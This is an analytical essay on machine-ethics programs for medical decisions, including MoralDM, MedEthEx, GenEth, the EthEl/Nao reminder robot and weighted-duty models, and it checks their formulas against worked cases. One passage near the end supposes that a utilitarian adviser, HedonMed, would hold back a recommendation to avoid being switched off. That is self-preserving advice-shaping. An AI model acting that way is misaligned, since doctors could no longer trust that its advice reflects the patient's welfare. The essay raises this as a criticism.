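Using 1 for ε does not produce that result either. The difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800, and the larger absolute value is 900. Even with k at its maximum of 1, the utilities would be close only if 1,800 were no more than 900. A positive utility can never be close to a negative one, because the difference between them is always greater than either absolute value. MoralDM's formulas therefore make the convoy's utilities distant, and under its rules the trucks would then go to the second camp.

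For two positive utilities, the formulas fail in the opposite direction. For example, if the utilities are 100 and 1,000, the program sets k to 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9. Since this is more than one half, ε is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. With a sacred value, k rises to about 1.01, which is outside the permitted range. The utilities then count as close, because the difference between them is 900, which is less than 1.01 × 1,000 = 1,010. They would still count as close if k were capped at 1, because 900 is also less than 1,000. Without a sacred value, k falls to about 0.79, so the limit is about 790 and the utilities count as distant.

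When something sacred is at stake, the program counts a tenfold difference, an order of magnitude in the ordinary sense, as close. Larger differences also count as close, because the program sets its limit equal to the difference it is about to test. For two positive utilities a and b, where b is larger, the limit 1 − a/b equals (b − a)/b, the difference divided by the larger utility. The pair is therefore close whether the program adds to that limit or leaves it unchanged.

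| Utilities | k | ε | k + ε | Difference ÷ larger utility | Result with a sacred value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.1 | Close |
| 100 and 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.9 | Close |
| 1 and 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | just over 1 | 0.999999 | Close |
| 900 and −900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Distant |
| 900 and −900, with the printed ε | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Distant |

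Without some further adjustment, the signs of the utilities therefore decide every case that involves a sacred value. If both utilities are positive, the program does nothing, even if acting would do a million times more good. If one is positive and the other negative, it maximises utility. Neither behaviour matches the threshold that Dehghani and colleagues describe.

The program chose inaction, so it presumably did classify the convoy's utilities as close. The code therefore probably differed from the formulas or used different numbers. It may have compared the deaths that follow from each choice, 100 and 1,000, instead of the net utilities. Those numbers would count as close with a sacred value and distant without one, as the papers report. Ignoring the minus sign would not produce these results, because 900 and 900 would count as close with or without a sacred value.

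A very large benefit might still override a sacred value if the program treated very different utilities separately. Dehghani and colleagues say that they calculate k from the utilities "assuming" that these are comparable, but the program could test this first. With Dague's numbers, 100 and 1,000 would fail the test because 100 is less than a fifth of 1,000. The convoy's utilities would also fail because they have opposite signs. However, the papers give no such test and no value of k for utilities that fail it.

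The program also adjusts k according to how an action causes harm, which could lower k again. For 100 and 1,000 to stop counting as close, k would have to fall from 1.01 to below 0.9. Subtracting ε once would only return k to exactly 0.9, and a difference equal to the limit still counts as close. The papers do not give the size of the adjustment for harm.

A fixed k would be a simpler repair for utilities with the same sign. If k were always 0.9 in cases with a sacred value, the value would hold unless one utility was more than ten times the other. Pairs with opposite signs would still need a different measure, such as the number of deaths.

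The publisher's summary of the 2011 chapter by Dehghani and colleagues repeats the convoy dilemma but gives no formulas, so it does not show whether the chapter corrects them. Blass and Forbus's 2015 version makes its final decision by analogy, so it does not need a rule for switching methods when utilities differ by an order of magnitude.

### Two accounts of causal structure

The adjustment for causal structure is also hard to reconstruct, because the two papers disagree about more than indirect harm. Both cite Waldmann and Dieterich's bomb experiment. Psychologists call the bomb the agent of harm and the person its patient, meaning the one who suffers it.

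| | *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* | *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* |
|---|---|---|
| People are more sensitive to numbers when they act on | The patient of harm | The agent of harm |
| The program is more sensitive to numbers when the choice acts on | The patient of harm | The patient of harm |
| Indirect harm makes the program | Less sensitive | More sensitive |

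*An Integrated Reasoning Approach* describes the psychology consistently with the bomb experiment, in which people accepted the sacrifice more readily when they acted on the bomb, but it gives the program the opposite setting. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning* describes the psychology the other way round, which matches the setting it gives the program, but it is inconsistent about indirect harm. It reports that people are less sensitive to numbers when they cause harm directly, then makes the program less sensitive when the harm is indirect.

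None of this affects the convoy example, because Dehghani and colleagues treat its two choices as having the same causal structure. It would affect a medical program, because one doctor might harm a patient directly with an injection and another might do so indirectly by giving the last bed to someone else. A program based on one paper would be more sensitive to the benefits when the harm is indirect, and a program based on the other would be less sensitive to them.

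### Pearl's definition of "ought"

MoralDM uses orders of magnitude to decide whether a rule applies. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had earlier used them to define obligation itself. In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993), Pearl interprets "you ought to do A if C" as a claim that, once you observe C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. He offers this as an account of advice about staying safe, which he distinguishes from demands that rest on moral convictions or other people's expectations.

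Pearl expresses both probabilities and utilities as powers of a very small number, ε, which is unrelated to MoralDM's modifier of the same name. Suppose ε is 1/100. An outcome with a surprise rank of 0 is a serious possibility, one with a rank of 1 has a probability of about 1 in 100, and one with a rank of 2 about 1 in 10,000. For utilities, a bearable outcome has a rank of 0, a very bad one has a rank of −1 (about −100), and a catastrophe might have a rank of −2 (about −10,000).

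Multiplying a probability by a utility then becomes subtraction. A catastrophe of size 2 with a surprise rank of 1 counts as a harm of size 1, just as 10,000 × 1/100 = 100. An action's rating is the largest such figure among its good outcomes minus the largest among its bad ones. Under this theory, you ought to do an action if its rating is higher than the rating for not doing it.

For the patient with the infection, death has a rank of −1 and survival a rank of 0. Without the antibiotic, death is a serious possibility, so refusing the drug has a rank of −1. With the drug, death would be surprising, which reduces the harm from 1 to 0. The patient therefore ought to take it, in Pearl's sense of what is safe.

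Pearl's theory gives a different answer about whether the professional should try to persuade him again. In the earlier numerical example, another conversation reduced the risk of death from 90% to 60%, so ordinary expected utility favoured it. But death remains a serious possibility in both cases, so both options have a rank of −1 and the theory yields no obligation either way. Many doctors would consider a reduction of 30 percentage points a very good reason to act.

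The patient's religious conviction does not enter this calculation unless a designer adds it. If pressing him to act against his faith has a rank of −1, it makes no difference, because the theory counts only the largest harm and does not add harms of equal rank. If it has a rank of −2, it outweighs his death, and the professional ought to accept the refusal. The ranks therefore work much like lexical priority, except that a grave harm can drop to a lower rank if it is improbable enough. Three deaths also count as no worse than one unless the designer gives them a different rank.

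Some choices have no clear rank. If an operation might cure a patient completely or kill him, and both are serious possibilities of the same size, the good and bad figures are equal and Pearl calls the result ambiguous. He suggests cautiously ranking such an action as if only the bad outcome counted, though he accepts that other attitudes are legitimate. Under that policy, a patient whose condition is bearable ought to decline the operation. A patient who will probably die without it has a rank of −1 either way, so the ranking does not distinguish the two choices.

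Pearl also insists that the calculation needs a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. Patients who are not on a ventilator are usually healthier than those who are, but a doctor does not make a patient healthier by removing the ventilator. Learning that something is true has different consequences from making it true, and probabilities alone do not distinguish the two. In Pearl's example, someone has no umbrella on a cloudy day. Without information about what people can control, his formula would support the advice that this person ought to stop the rain.

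Pearl used this point to criticise deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation and permission. Deontic logicians had tried to represent "ought" with a single symbol governed by general principles. Pearl argued that an obligation depends on beliefs, causes and desires, and that most of the proposed principles fail for some choice of these. One of the few that survive is that if you ought to do something whether or not C is true, you ought to do it without checking C. His criticism is strongest for practical advice. A deontic rule against treating a competent adult who refuses is not meant as a claim about expected utility, so a case in which breaking the rule does more good is not a counterexample.

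MoralDM and Pearl's theory therefore have different weaknesses as models for a medical adviser. MoralDM has no probabilities. Pearl's theory includes probabilities and causes but, unlike MoralDM, has no rule that is independent of utility.

### Imprecise values and sharp boundaries

A clinician may be sure that death is far worse than a day of nausea without knowing whether it is 500 or 50,000 times worse. If a program needs exact utilities, someone has to invent that number, but a coarse comparison requires only the judgment the clinician can make. Coarse comparisons also suit the way people estimate. *Optimal Choice of Granularity in Commonsense Estimation* (Hobbs and Kreinovich) notes that people asked to guess the size of a crowd are comfortable choosing between 100, 300 and 1,000, but less comfortable with finer steps or with only 100 and 1,000 to choose from.

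Coarse magnitudes also resolve some questions that simpler methods cannot. If a program records only that a drug lowers the risk of a clot and raises the risk of bleeding, it cannot determine whether the drug is good for the patient overall. It can if it also records that one effect is negligible compared with the other. *Qualitative probability and order of magnitude reasoning* applies ROM(K) to this problem to reduce the number of "unknown" results in networks that record only whether one event makes another more or less likely.

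In *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, Marinescu and Wilson (2012) measured how much information such methods lose. They rounded the probabilities and utilities in decision problems to orders of magnitude and compared the resulting plans with the best plan for the exact numbers. In one problem, a prospector can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill for oil. The best plan is to take the test and drill if the results are promising, which has an expected utility of 42.75. Rounding in steps of a factor of ten made this plan indistinguishable from drilling without the test, which has an expected utility of 20. Rounding in steps of a factor of 1,000 made all 128 plans appear equally good.

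They also generated random problems. When every utility was positive, the set of tied plans almost always included one nearly as good as the best, and with the finest rounding a typical plan from the set lost less than 10%. When half the utilities were negative, the errors were much larger and spanned two or three orders of magnitude. A benefit and a harm of the same order can nearly cancel, and the program cannot determine which is bigger after rounding them. Medical decisions usually involve both, so the results for mixed utilities are more relevant.

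Rounding can also separate utilities that are nearly equal and group ones that are far apart. With powers of ten, utilities of 99 and 101 belong to different orders of magnitude, while 101 and 999 belong to the same one. ROM(R) avoids this by comparing the two numbers with each other instead of sorting them into fixed bins, but it still has a boundary, which the user sets. With a limit of 10%, 99 is close to 101 and 90 is close to 100, but 89 is not close to 100.

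A wrong classification near the boundary may only make an engineer's description slightly misleading, but in a program like MoralDM it can reverse the decision. If k is fixed at 0.9 and the program compares deaths, it leaves the convoy on its route when 1,000 people are at risk in the second camp and diverts it when 1,001 are. Any threshold has this property, but here the inputs are rough estimates. If aid workers believe that between 800 and 1,200 people are at risk, the decision depends on which number in that range someone enters.

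Another problem arises with more than two options. Suppose a program recommends the less intrusive of two treatments if their benefits are within 10% of each other, and otherwise recommends the more beneficial one. Surgery has a benefit of 100, an injection 91 and a tablet 83. The program recommends the injection over surgery and the tablet over the injection, because in each case the benefits are close and the recommended treatment is less intrusive. But it recommends surgery over the tablet, because 83 is not within 10% of 100. Whichever treatment the doctor chooses, the program would recommend another over it.

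This problem doesn't arise in MoralDM, because its dilemmas offer only two choices. A medical program could avoid it by choosing the least intrusive treatment whose benefit is close to that of the most beneficial one, which here would be the injection. It could also accept a range for each estimate and test whether the recommendation changes within that range. If the tablet's benefit might be anywhere from 80 to 95, the recommendation changes at 90, and the doctor would know that the estimate is too imprecise to decide between the tablet and the injection.

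## MedEthEx: learning which duty prevails when a patient refuses treatment

MedEthEx also works with coarse quantities, but it learned when one duty gives way to another instead of having its designers choose. Ethicists decided a few cases, and the program searched for a rule that fitted their decisions. Anderson and colleagues limited it to the dilemma in the antibiotic case, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Three of the four principles of medical ethics apply: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. The designers left justice for later, when they hoped to find out how far bioethicists agree about it.

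MedEthEx's designers chose medicine partly for practical reasons. Clinicians usually know enough to judge how strongly a duty applies, and the designers believed that bioethicists agree with each other more than specialists in other branches of applied ethics do. The method depends on that agreement because the program can learn only from cases that experts have settled.

### Scoring the two actions

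MedEthEx represents each action by three whole numbers, one for each duty. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means the action violates it.

| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve quality of life significantly | Follows the patient's wishes, believing the decision fully autonomous |
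| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve quality of life somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes, doubting that the decision is fully autonomous |
| 0 | Likely neither to cause nor to prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve quality of life | Not used |
| −1 | Likely to cause some preventable harm | The other action would likely have brought some improvement | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
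| −2 | Likely to cause severe preventable harm | The other action would likely have brought significant improvement | Not used |

Autonomy never scores 0 because it is always at stake in this dilemma, and it never scores −2 because nobody forces treatment on the patient.

For the man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, trying again to persuade him scores +2 on non-maleficence, +2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The −2 on non-maleficence applies even though the doctor does nothing to hurt him, so MedEthEx, unlike MoralDM, does not favor inaction. The scores for trying again are generous because they are based on preventing his death, when the doctor can only talk to him again and may well fail to change his mind.

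In the design that Anderson and colleagues describe, the program asks questions about the case and follows a branching chart for each duty, so clinicians do not have to enter the scores themselves. Each answer leads to another question, a score or a request for more information. Ethicists supply the knowledge behind the charts. The autonomy score depends on whether the patient understands enough and is free of external and internal constraints. Failing either test lowers the score for accepting the refusal from +2 to +1.

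### Learning from four cases

The program learns by inductive logic programming, a technique that infers logical rules from examples. The designer supplies positive examples, in which a relation holds, and negative examples, in which it does not. The program then searches for a set of rules that covers every positive example and no negative one. In MedEthEx, the relation is the predicate *supersedes(Action1, Action2)*, which is true when the first action is ethically preferable to the second.

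The rules compare the two actions duty by duty. ΔN is the first action's score for non-maleficence minus the second's, and ΔB and ΔA are the same differences for beneficence and autonomy. In a 2006 conference paper on MedEthEx, presented to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the team writes these comparisons with another predicate, *favors*, which records which action a duty supports and by how much.

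The team's article in an IEEE magazine the same year reports four training cases, beginning with the religious refusal of the antibiotic. Another patient, who has a virus that must run its course, refuses a medicine that could only ease his symptoms because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself he does not have cancer. The last patient has a large benign growth on his face, which has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor believes he is depressed.

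| Case | Ethicists' choice | ΔN | ΔB | ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Facial surgery | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Each row lists the scores of the ethicists' chosen action minus those of the rejected action. Reversing the signs gives a negative example, since the rejected action must not supersede the chosen one.

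The program starts with a rule under which every action supersedes every other. It then raises the rule's minimum values for ΔN, ΔB and ΔA until no negative example fits, and adds another clause if a positive example no longer fits either. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes these steps for a later version of the program, and one can follow them by hand for the four cases.

The negative example from the antibiotic case is (+4, +4, −3). Its values for harm and benefit are the highest possible, so only a minimum for autonomy can exclude it, and the rule becomes ΔA ≥ −2. The virus case adds the negative example (0, +2, −2), which still satisfies that rule. Raising the minimum to ΔA ≥ −1 excludes both negative examples and keeps both positive ones. Accepting a refusal always scores 2 or 3 points higher on autonomy than the alternative, so after two cases the program has learned to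 accept every refusal.

The chemotherapy case contradicts this, because the ethicists want the doctor to try again. No single set of minimum values fits all three verdicts, so the rule splits into separate clauses. The surgery case adds another clause. The finished rule exactly matches the one in the IEEE article. The AAAI paper, however, reports five training cases instead of four and gives a different limit for autonomy in one clause.

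### The learned principle

In the IEEE version, Action1 supersedes Action2 if at least one of these clauses is true:

- ΔA ≥ 3
- ΔN ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
- ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2
- ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2

The article also lists minimum values of −4 for the differences omitted here, but these exclude no cases because −4 is the lowest possible difference. In words, a professional should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. Otherwise, the professional should accept it.

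Suppose an antibiotic would prevent only mild complications, and a patient refuses it because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scores +1, +1 and −1, and accepting scores −1, −1 and +2. Accepting has differences of −2, −2 and +3, which satisfy ΔA ≥ 3. Trying again has differences of +2, +2 and −3, which satisfy none of the clauses, so the program recommends accepting. If the same patient refused because of a false rumour, accepting would score only +1 on autonomy. Trying again would then have differences of +2, +2 and −2, which satisfy the clause with ΔN ≥ 1, so the program would recommend trying again.

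The dilemma has 18 possible cases if trying again to persuade the patient prevents whatever harm or loss of benefit accepting the refusal would bring. Each case combines one of three levels of harm, one of three levels of lost benefit and one of two levels of autonomy.

| Harm if the refusal stands | Benefit lost | Fully autonomous (+2) | Not fully autonomous (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | None (0) | Accept | Accept |
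| None (0) | Some (−1) | Accept | Accept (virus) |
| None (0) | Significant (−2) | Accept | Try again (surgery) |
| Some (−1) | None (0) | Accept | Try again |
| Some (−1) | Some (−1) | Accept | Try again (chemotherapy) |
| Some (−1) | Significant (−2) | Accept | Try again |
| Severe (−2) | None (0) | Accept | Try again |
| Severe (−2) | Some (−1) | Accept | Try again |
| Severe (−2) | Significant (−2) | Accept (antibiotic) | Try again |

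The numbers in brackets are the scores for accepting. In every row, trying again scores −1 on autonomy, and its scores on the other two duties are those for accepting with the sign reversed.

Four training cases were enough to cover the other 14, which Anderson and colleagues take as support for their method. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because common sense is enough to settle 12 of the 14 from the training cases. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one that will do less harm. She should also challenge a refusal that risks more harm and more loss of benefit than one she should already challenge.

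Only two verdicts required the program to go further. They concern refusals that are not fully autonomous and that risk some or severe harm but no loss in quality of life. An example might be a man who refuses blood pressure tablets because of a false rumour, since the tablets could prevent a stroke without making him feel any better. The verdict to try again seems right, but two cases are too few to show that the program can reliably extend ethicists' judgment.

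The designers also think the principle supports Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to help them, because any harm justifies challenging the patient's refusal, while a loss of benefit justifies it only if severe. But their scale for non-maleficence includes harm that the doctor merely fails to prevent, so it does not draw Ross's distinction. Avoiding harm and doing good also always favour the same action in this dilemma, so the program never had to weigh one duty against the other.

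The principle can contradict itself when non-maleficence and beneficence favour different actions. For example, two treatments may respect autonomy equally, while one scores 1 point higher on non-maleficence and the other 3 points higher on beneficence. The clause with ΔN ≥ 1 makes the first treatment supersede the second, and the clause with ΔB ≥ 3 makes the second supersede the first. The designers planned to test the principle on other dilemmas involving these duties, and it would need new training cases to handle a choice like this.

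### A refusal that no harm can outweigh

Anderson and colleagues chose prima facie duties because each can give way to a stronger one, but the program learned that, in this dilemma, the duty to respect a fully autonomous refusal never gives way. Accepting such a refusal scores 3 points higher on autonomy than the alternative, which satisfies ΔA ≥ 3 whatever the other scores are. No weighted sum could have produced this principle, because the two verdicts place incompatible requirements on the weights. The antibiotic verdict requires three times autonomy's weight to exceed four times the combined weight of the other duties, and the chemotherapy verdict requires that combined weight to exceed autonomy's weight.

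The program learned its near-absolute rule from the antibiotic case, in which the ethicists accepted a refusal although harm and lost benefit were both at −2, the bottom of the scale. No later case about one patient could therefore give the program a stronger reason to try again to change the patient's mind. The scores also cover only the patient, so the recommendation would be the same even if the infection could spread to the rest of a ward.

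Whether the refusal counts as fully autonomous changes seven of the nine pairs of verdicts in the table. A man who has held his religious beliefs all his life clearly gets +2. If a patient converted two months ago, one clinician might see a sincere conviction and another a value that is likely to change, which the designers list as an internal constraint. The program would then give the two clinicians opposite advice about the same patient, and each would think it had applied the principle correctly.

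Harm can also affect the answer indirectly. Buchanan and Brock thought that a patient needs better understanding to make a graver decision competently. A clinician who takes the same view when answering the questions about autonomy will give +2 to fewer patients when death is likely. The rule would still be absolute, but she would apply it less often in the cases where it matters most.

### EthEl and the Nao robot

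The Andersons next used the principle in EthEl, a design for a robot that reminds elderly patients to take their medication. EthEl has to decide when to remind a patient and, if the patient still refuses, when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. Notifying the overseer replaces trying again.

Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a working demonstration on Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could walk to a patient, hand over the medicine, talk about it and e-mail the overseer. The overseer entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, the greatest benefit of taking it and how long that benefit would last. From these figures the robot calculated how the scores changed over time. Early on, a reminder would intrude on the patient for little reason. As the danger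 grew, reminding the patient and eventually notifying the overseer became preferable. The Andersons believed Nao was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

Nao's principle differed from MedEthEx's. According to Scientific American, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This version omits the condition that the decision is not fully autonomous, although the article assumes that the patient is a competent adult.

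Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, print a medication-reminder principle in full. It scores harm and autonomy from −1 to +1 and benefit from −2 to +2. Notifying is preferable if any of these clauses is true:

- it is at least 1 point better at minimising harm
- it is at least 3 points better on benefit
- it is no more than 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy

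In the example, notifying scores −1 on autonomy and leaving the patient alone scores +1, so notifying is 2 points worse and fails the last clause. The other two clauses do not include autonomy, so any difference in harm is enough for the robot to report the patient.

MedEthEx and the reminder robot rank the same duties in opposite orders. Under MedEthEx, a man who refuses a tablet because of lifelong religious beliefs would face no further persuasion, but the robot would notify his doctor as soon as it predicted harm. One could defend the difference, since a doctor who receives an e-mail can still respect the refusal. But the robot could not have made an exception for this man, because its scale has only one positive level for autonomy and so cannot distinguish his conviction from forgetfulness.

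Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later ran the general method in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

### GenEth and the ethicists' test

GenEth, the general version of the learning program, can find gaps like this. It starts with no duties. An ethicist describes a case, names the features that matter and states which action is right, and the program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must then add a feature or extend a scale.

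The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. To describe a case in which the driver starts to brake for a bale of hay while another vehicle follows too closely to stop, the ethicist had to extend the scale for imminent harm to people from ±1 to ±2. The check works only if someone thinks of the right case. The reminder program, for example, would have needed a similar correction if someone had given it the case of the religious patient with the verdict "do not notify". His scores would have matched those of a patient whose refusal warranted a notification, so the ethicist would have had to add another level of autonomy.

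Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the program's answers with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. A majority agreed with it on every question, and all five did so on 17.

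One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without those answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, where the program was bound to repeat the verdicts it had learned. On those questions, the test measures whether other ethicists share the trainer's opinions, but not how well the program handles new cases.

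Treatment refusal, MedEthEx's original subject, produced the most disagreement. Anderson and Anderson reply that autonomous systems are less likely to be given this task because it is so ethically sensitive, and they hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They also expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise agreement. It probably would, but the result would be weaker evidence about real patients, in whose cases the relevant features are not already picked out.

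In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot. Design and Implementation*, Misselhorn (2019) questions the use of ethicists at all. She argues that reasonable people hold different views of a good life, and that a care robot should learn from the people it looks after. She also considers three principles too few because they omit privacy and dignity and do not separate physical health from mental well-being. Her proposed robot would present its user with scenarios, such as whether to intervene when someone has not moved for a while, and build a profile of how much that person values health, privacy and independence. It would keep adjusting the profile as the user commented on its decisions.

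This would suit a reminder robot better than one fixed principle, because some people welcome interruptions and others resent them. It is riskier for patients like the man with the facial growth, because a robot that learned his values would learn that he expects to remain an outcast, whereas the ethicists saw his resignation as a reason to talk to him again. Misselhorn recognises this problem, which philosophers call adaptive preference, and suggests discussing people's values with them in interviews or focus groups rather than just recording what they say.

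### The utilitarian objection

The Andersons rejected both utilitarianism and Kant's absolute duties because they thought no single principle could capture the conflicts in moral decisions. They argued that a theory with several prima facie duties can include the strengths of both and allow "needed exceptions".

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, reply that this begs the question. People do make exceptions to the rule of producing the most happiness, but the dispute is over whether those exceptions are justified. They defend satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that an action is acceptable if its expected results, measured only in happiness, are good enough.

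*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes an imaginary adviser called HedonMed that would work this way. It would start from the same expert judgments as EthEl but could abandon them as it learned more about what makes people happy. Autonomy would still matter, because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives, but HedonMed would override it in the rare cases where a patient's welfare required doing so.

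When HedonMed lacked time or information, it would fall back on rules of thumb. This idea comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought people should follow simple moral rules in daily life and calculate consequences only under better conditions. In one example, the family of a hospice patient disagrees about whether morphine will ease the patient's last days or dull them. Until the facts are clearer, the patient may reasonably follow a rule such as taking the medicine the doctor prescribes.

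The objection exposes a limit of the Andersons' method. If ethicists share a mistake, a program that learns from them will copy it, and a test that measures agreement with ethicists will not detect it. But HedonMed would begin with the same experts' judgments, and Lucas and Comstock give no procedure for measuring happiness well enough to correct them.

Lucas and Comstock also misdescribe how EthEl decides, saying that it adds the three scores for each action and chooses the higher total. Suppose that reminding a patient scores +2, +2 and −1, and leaving her alone scores −2, −2 and +2, with autonomy as the third score. The totals are 3 and −2, so the robot would remind her. Under the learned principle, it would leave her alone, because that action scores 3 points higher on autonomy. Elsewhere, they recognise that EthEl would never override a fully autonomous decision, which is incompatible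 with adding the scores.

If HedonMed predicted that people would find a recommendation so inhumane that they would switch the system off, it would have a decisive reason to withhold the recommendation. A doctor could not then know whether its advice reflected the patient's welfare or a prediction of the doctor's own reaction.

Lucas and Comstock argue that their theory reaches the same verdict as prima facie duties in the case of the reminder robot. That case is a poor test of the difference, because both theories favour leaving a patient alone when she is late with a tablet and the delay is harmless, and stepping in when it becomes dangerous. The theories differ more clearly when a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. MedEthEx recommends accepting the refusal even if the patient will die, while a utilitarian adviser would recommend another conversation unless the distress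 it caused outweighed the chance of saving his life. Lucas and Comstock say in a note that they will not address how far a machine's decisions must agree with a patient's religious views.

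## Weighted duties, with and without a fixed rule

No weighted sum of duties could have reproduced the verdicts that MedEthEx learned from. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, used a weighted sum anyway and repaired it with one fixed rule. Their program scores each action from −1 to 1 on the same three duties, according to how far the action serves or frustrates each one. It multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds the results:

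morality = 1 × autonomy + 0.74 × non-maleficence + 0.52 × beneficence

If an action scores 1 on autonomy, the highest possible value, the program adds a bonus of 2. It then picks the action with the highest total.

The order of the weights comes from MedEthEx's learned principle, which the Andersons present as the consensus in medical ethics. Pontier and Hoorn gave autonomy the greatest weight because the learned principle protects every fully autonomous refusal. They ranked non-maleficence above beneficence because any harm can justify challenging a refusal that is not fully autonomous, while a loss of benefit must be severe to do so. They give no reason for the exact figures of 0.74 and 0.52.

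When a man refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, accepting his refusal scores 1 on autonomy and −1 on each of the other duties, for a weighted total of 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26. Trying again to persuade him scores −0.5 on autonomy and 1 on each of the others, for a total of −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Under the weights alone, the doctor would therefore try again to persuade him. The bonus raises the total for accepting to 1.74, making it the higher-scoring option.

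### Six simulations

Pontier and Hoorn ran the program on six dilemmas and compared its choices with the answers they took from Buchanan and Brock. The scores are half those MedEthEx would assign. The table lists each action's scores in the order autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence. The totals in brackets leave out the bonus.

| Refusal | Accept | Total | Try again | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
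| Life-saving antibiotic, irrational fear | 0.5, −1, −1 | −0.76 | −0.5, 1, 1 | 0.76 | Try again |
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | 1, −1, −1 | 1.74 (−0.26) | −0.5, 1, 1 | 0.76 | Accept |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, religious belief | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 2.37 (0.37) | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.13 | Accept |
| Relief from a virus's symptoms, false rumour | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.24 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −0.24 | Accept |
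| Chemotherapy, denial of the cancer | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.13 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.13 | Try again |
| Facial surgery, resignation | 0.5, 0, −1 | −0.02 | −0.5, 0, 1 | 0.02 | Try again |

All six choices match the ethicists' answers. The totals here follow the formula exactly and differ slightly from those Pontier and Hoorn print. For the religious refusal, they give 1.70 with the bonus and −0.3 without it, apparently because they rounded −0.26 before adding 2. Their figures for the fear, virus and surgery cases are also off by a few hundredths. None of these differences changes a choice.

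They acknowledge that Anderson and colleagues were right about weights, since they had to add the rule to handle the life-saving antibiotic and the religious patient, but they point out that the other five cases did not need it. Better weights would not have helped, because the religious refusal and the chemotherapy case require incompatible weights.

With the rule in place, matching all six cases is little evidence that the weights are right. The surgery case requires beneficence to weigh more than 0.5, so 0.52 only just passes, and the virus case requires it to weigh less than 1. The only remaining requirement is that the other two duties together weigh between 1 and 1.75. A program with weights of 0.2 for non-maleficence and 0.9 for beneficence would also get all six right, although it reverses the order that Pontier and Hoorn defend.

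Their weights violate the principle they derived the order from. Suppose a false rumour leads a man to refuse a tablet that would prevent a minor complication but would not make him feel any better. MedEthEx recommends trying again to persuade him. In the weighted program, accepting his refusal scores 0.5 − 0.37 = 0.13 and trying again scores −0.13, so the doctor accepts it. The two programs agree on MedEthEx's other 17 possible cases. They would agree on this one too only if non-maleficence weighed more than autonomy.

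A 2015 hybrid program that combined rule-utilitarianism, prima facie duties and reasoning from earlier cases also matched the conduct of medical professionals in all six of its clinical simulations, though six is again a small number.

### How large the bonus has to be

Pontier and Hoorn added the rule so that the program would never question a fully autonomous patient's decision. A bonus of 2 achieves this in their simulations but does not guarantee it.

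The guarantee has to hold even when the worst action that earns the bonus competes with the best action that does not. The worst action respects autonomy completely, which scores 1, but scores −1 on both other duties, for a total of 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26 before the bonus. Its best rival scores just under 1 on autonomy and 1 on both other duties, for a total just under 1 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 2.26. The gap can be arbitrarily close to 2.26 + 0.26 = 2.52, so the bonus has to be at least 2.52. In general, it must be at least twice the combined weight of the other duties.

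With a bonus of 2, the religious patient's refusal totals 1.74. An alternative with the greatest possible benefit has a lower total only if it scores less than 0.48 on autonomy. Trying again always scores −0.5 on autonomy in the six simulations, so any bonus above 1.02 would rank the refusal higher, even if trying again had the greatest possible benefit.

A doctor often has more than two options, though. She might accept the man's refusal for now and ask a member of his congregation who does take medicines to talk to him. If she scores this option 0.5 on autonomy and 1 on the other duties, its total is 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, which is 0.02 more than accepting the refusal outright. Choosing it may be good advice, but the rule was supposed to exclude it.

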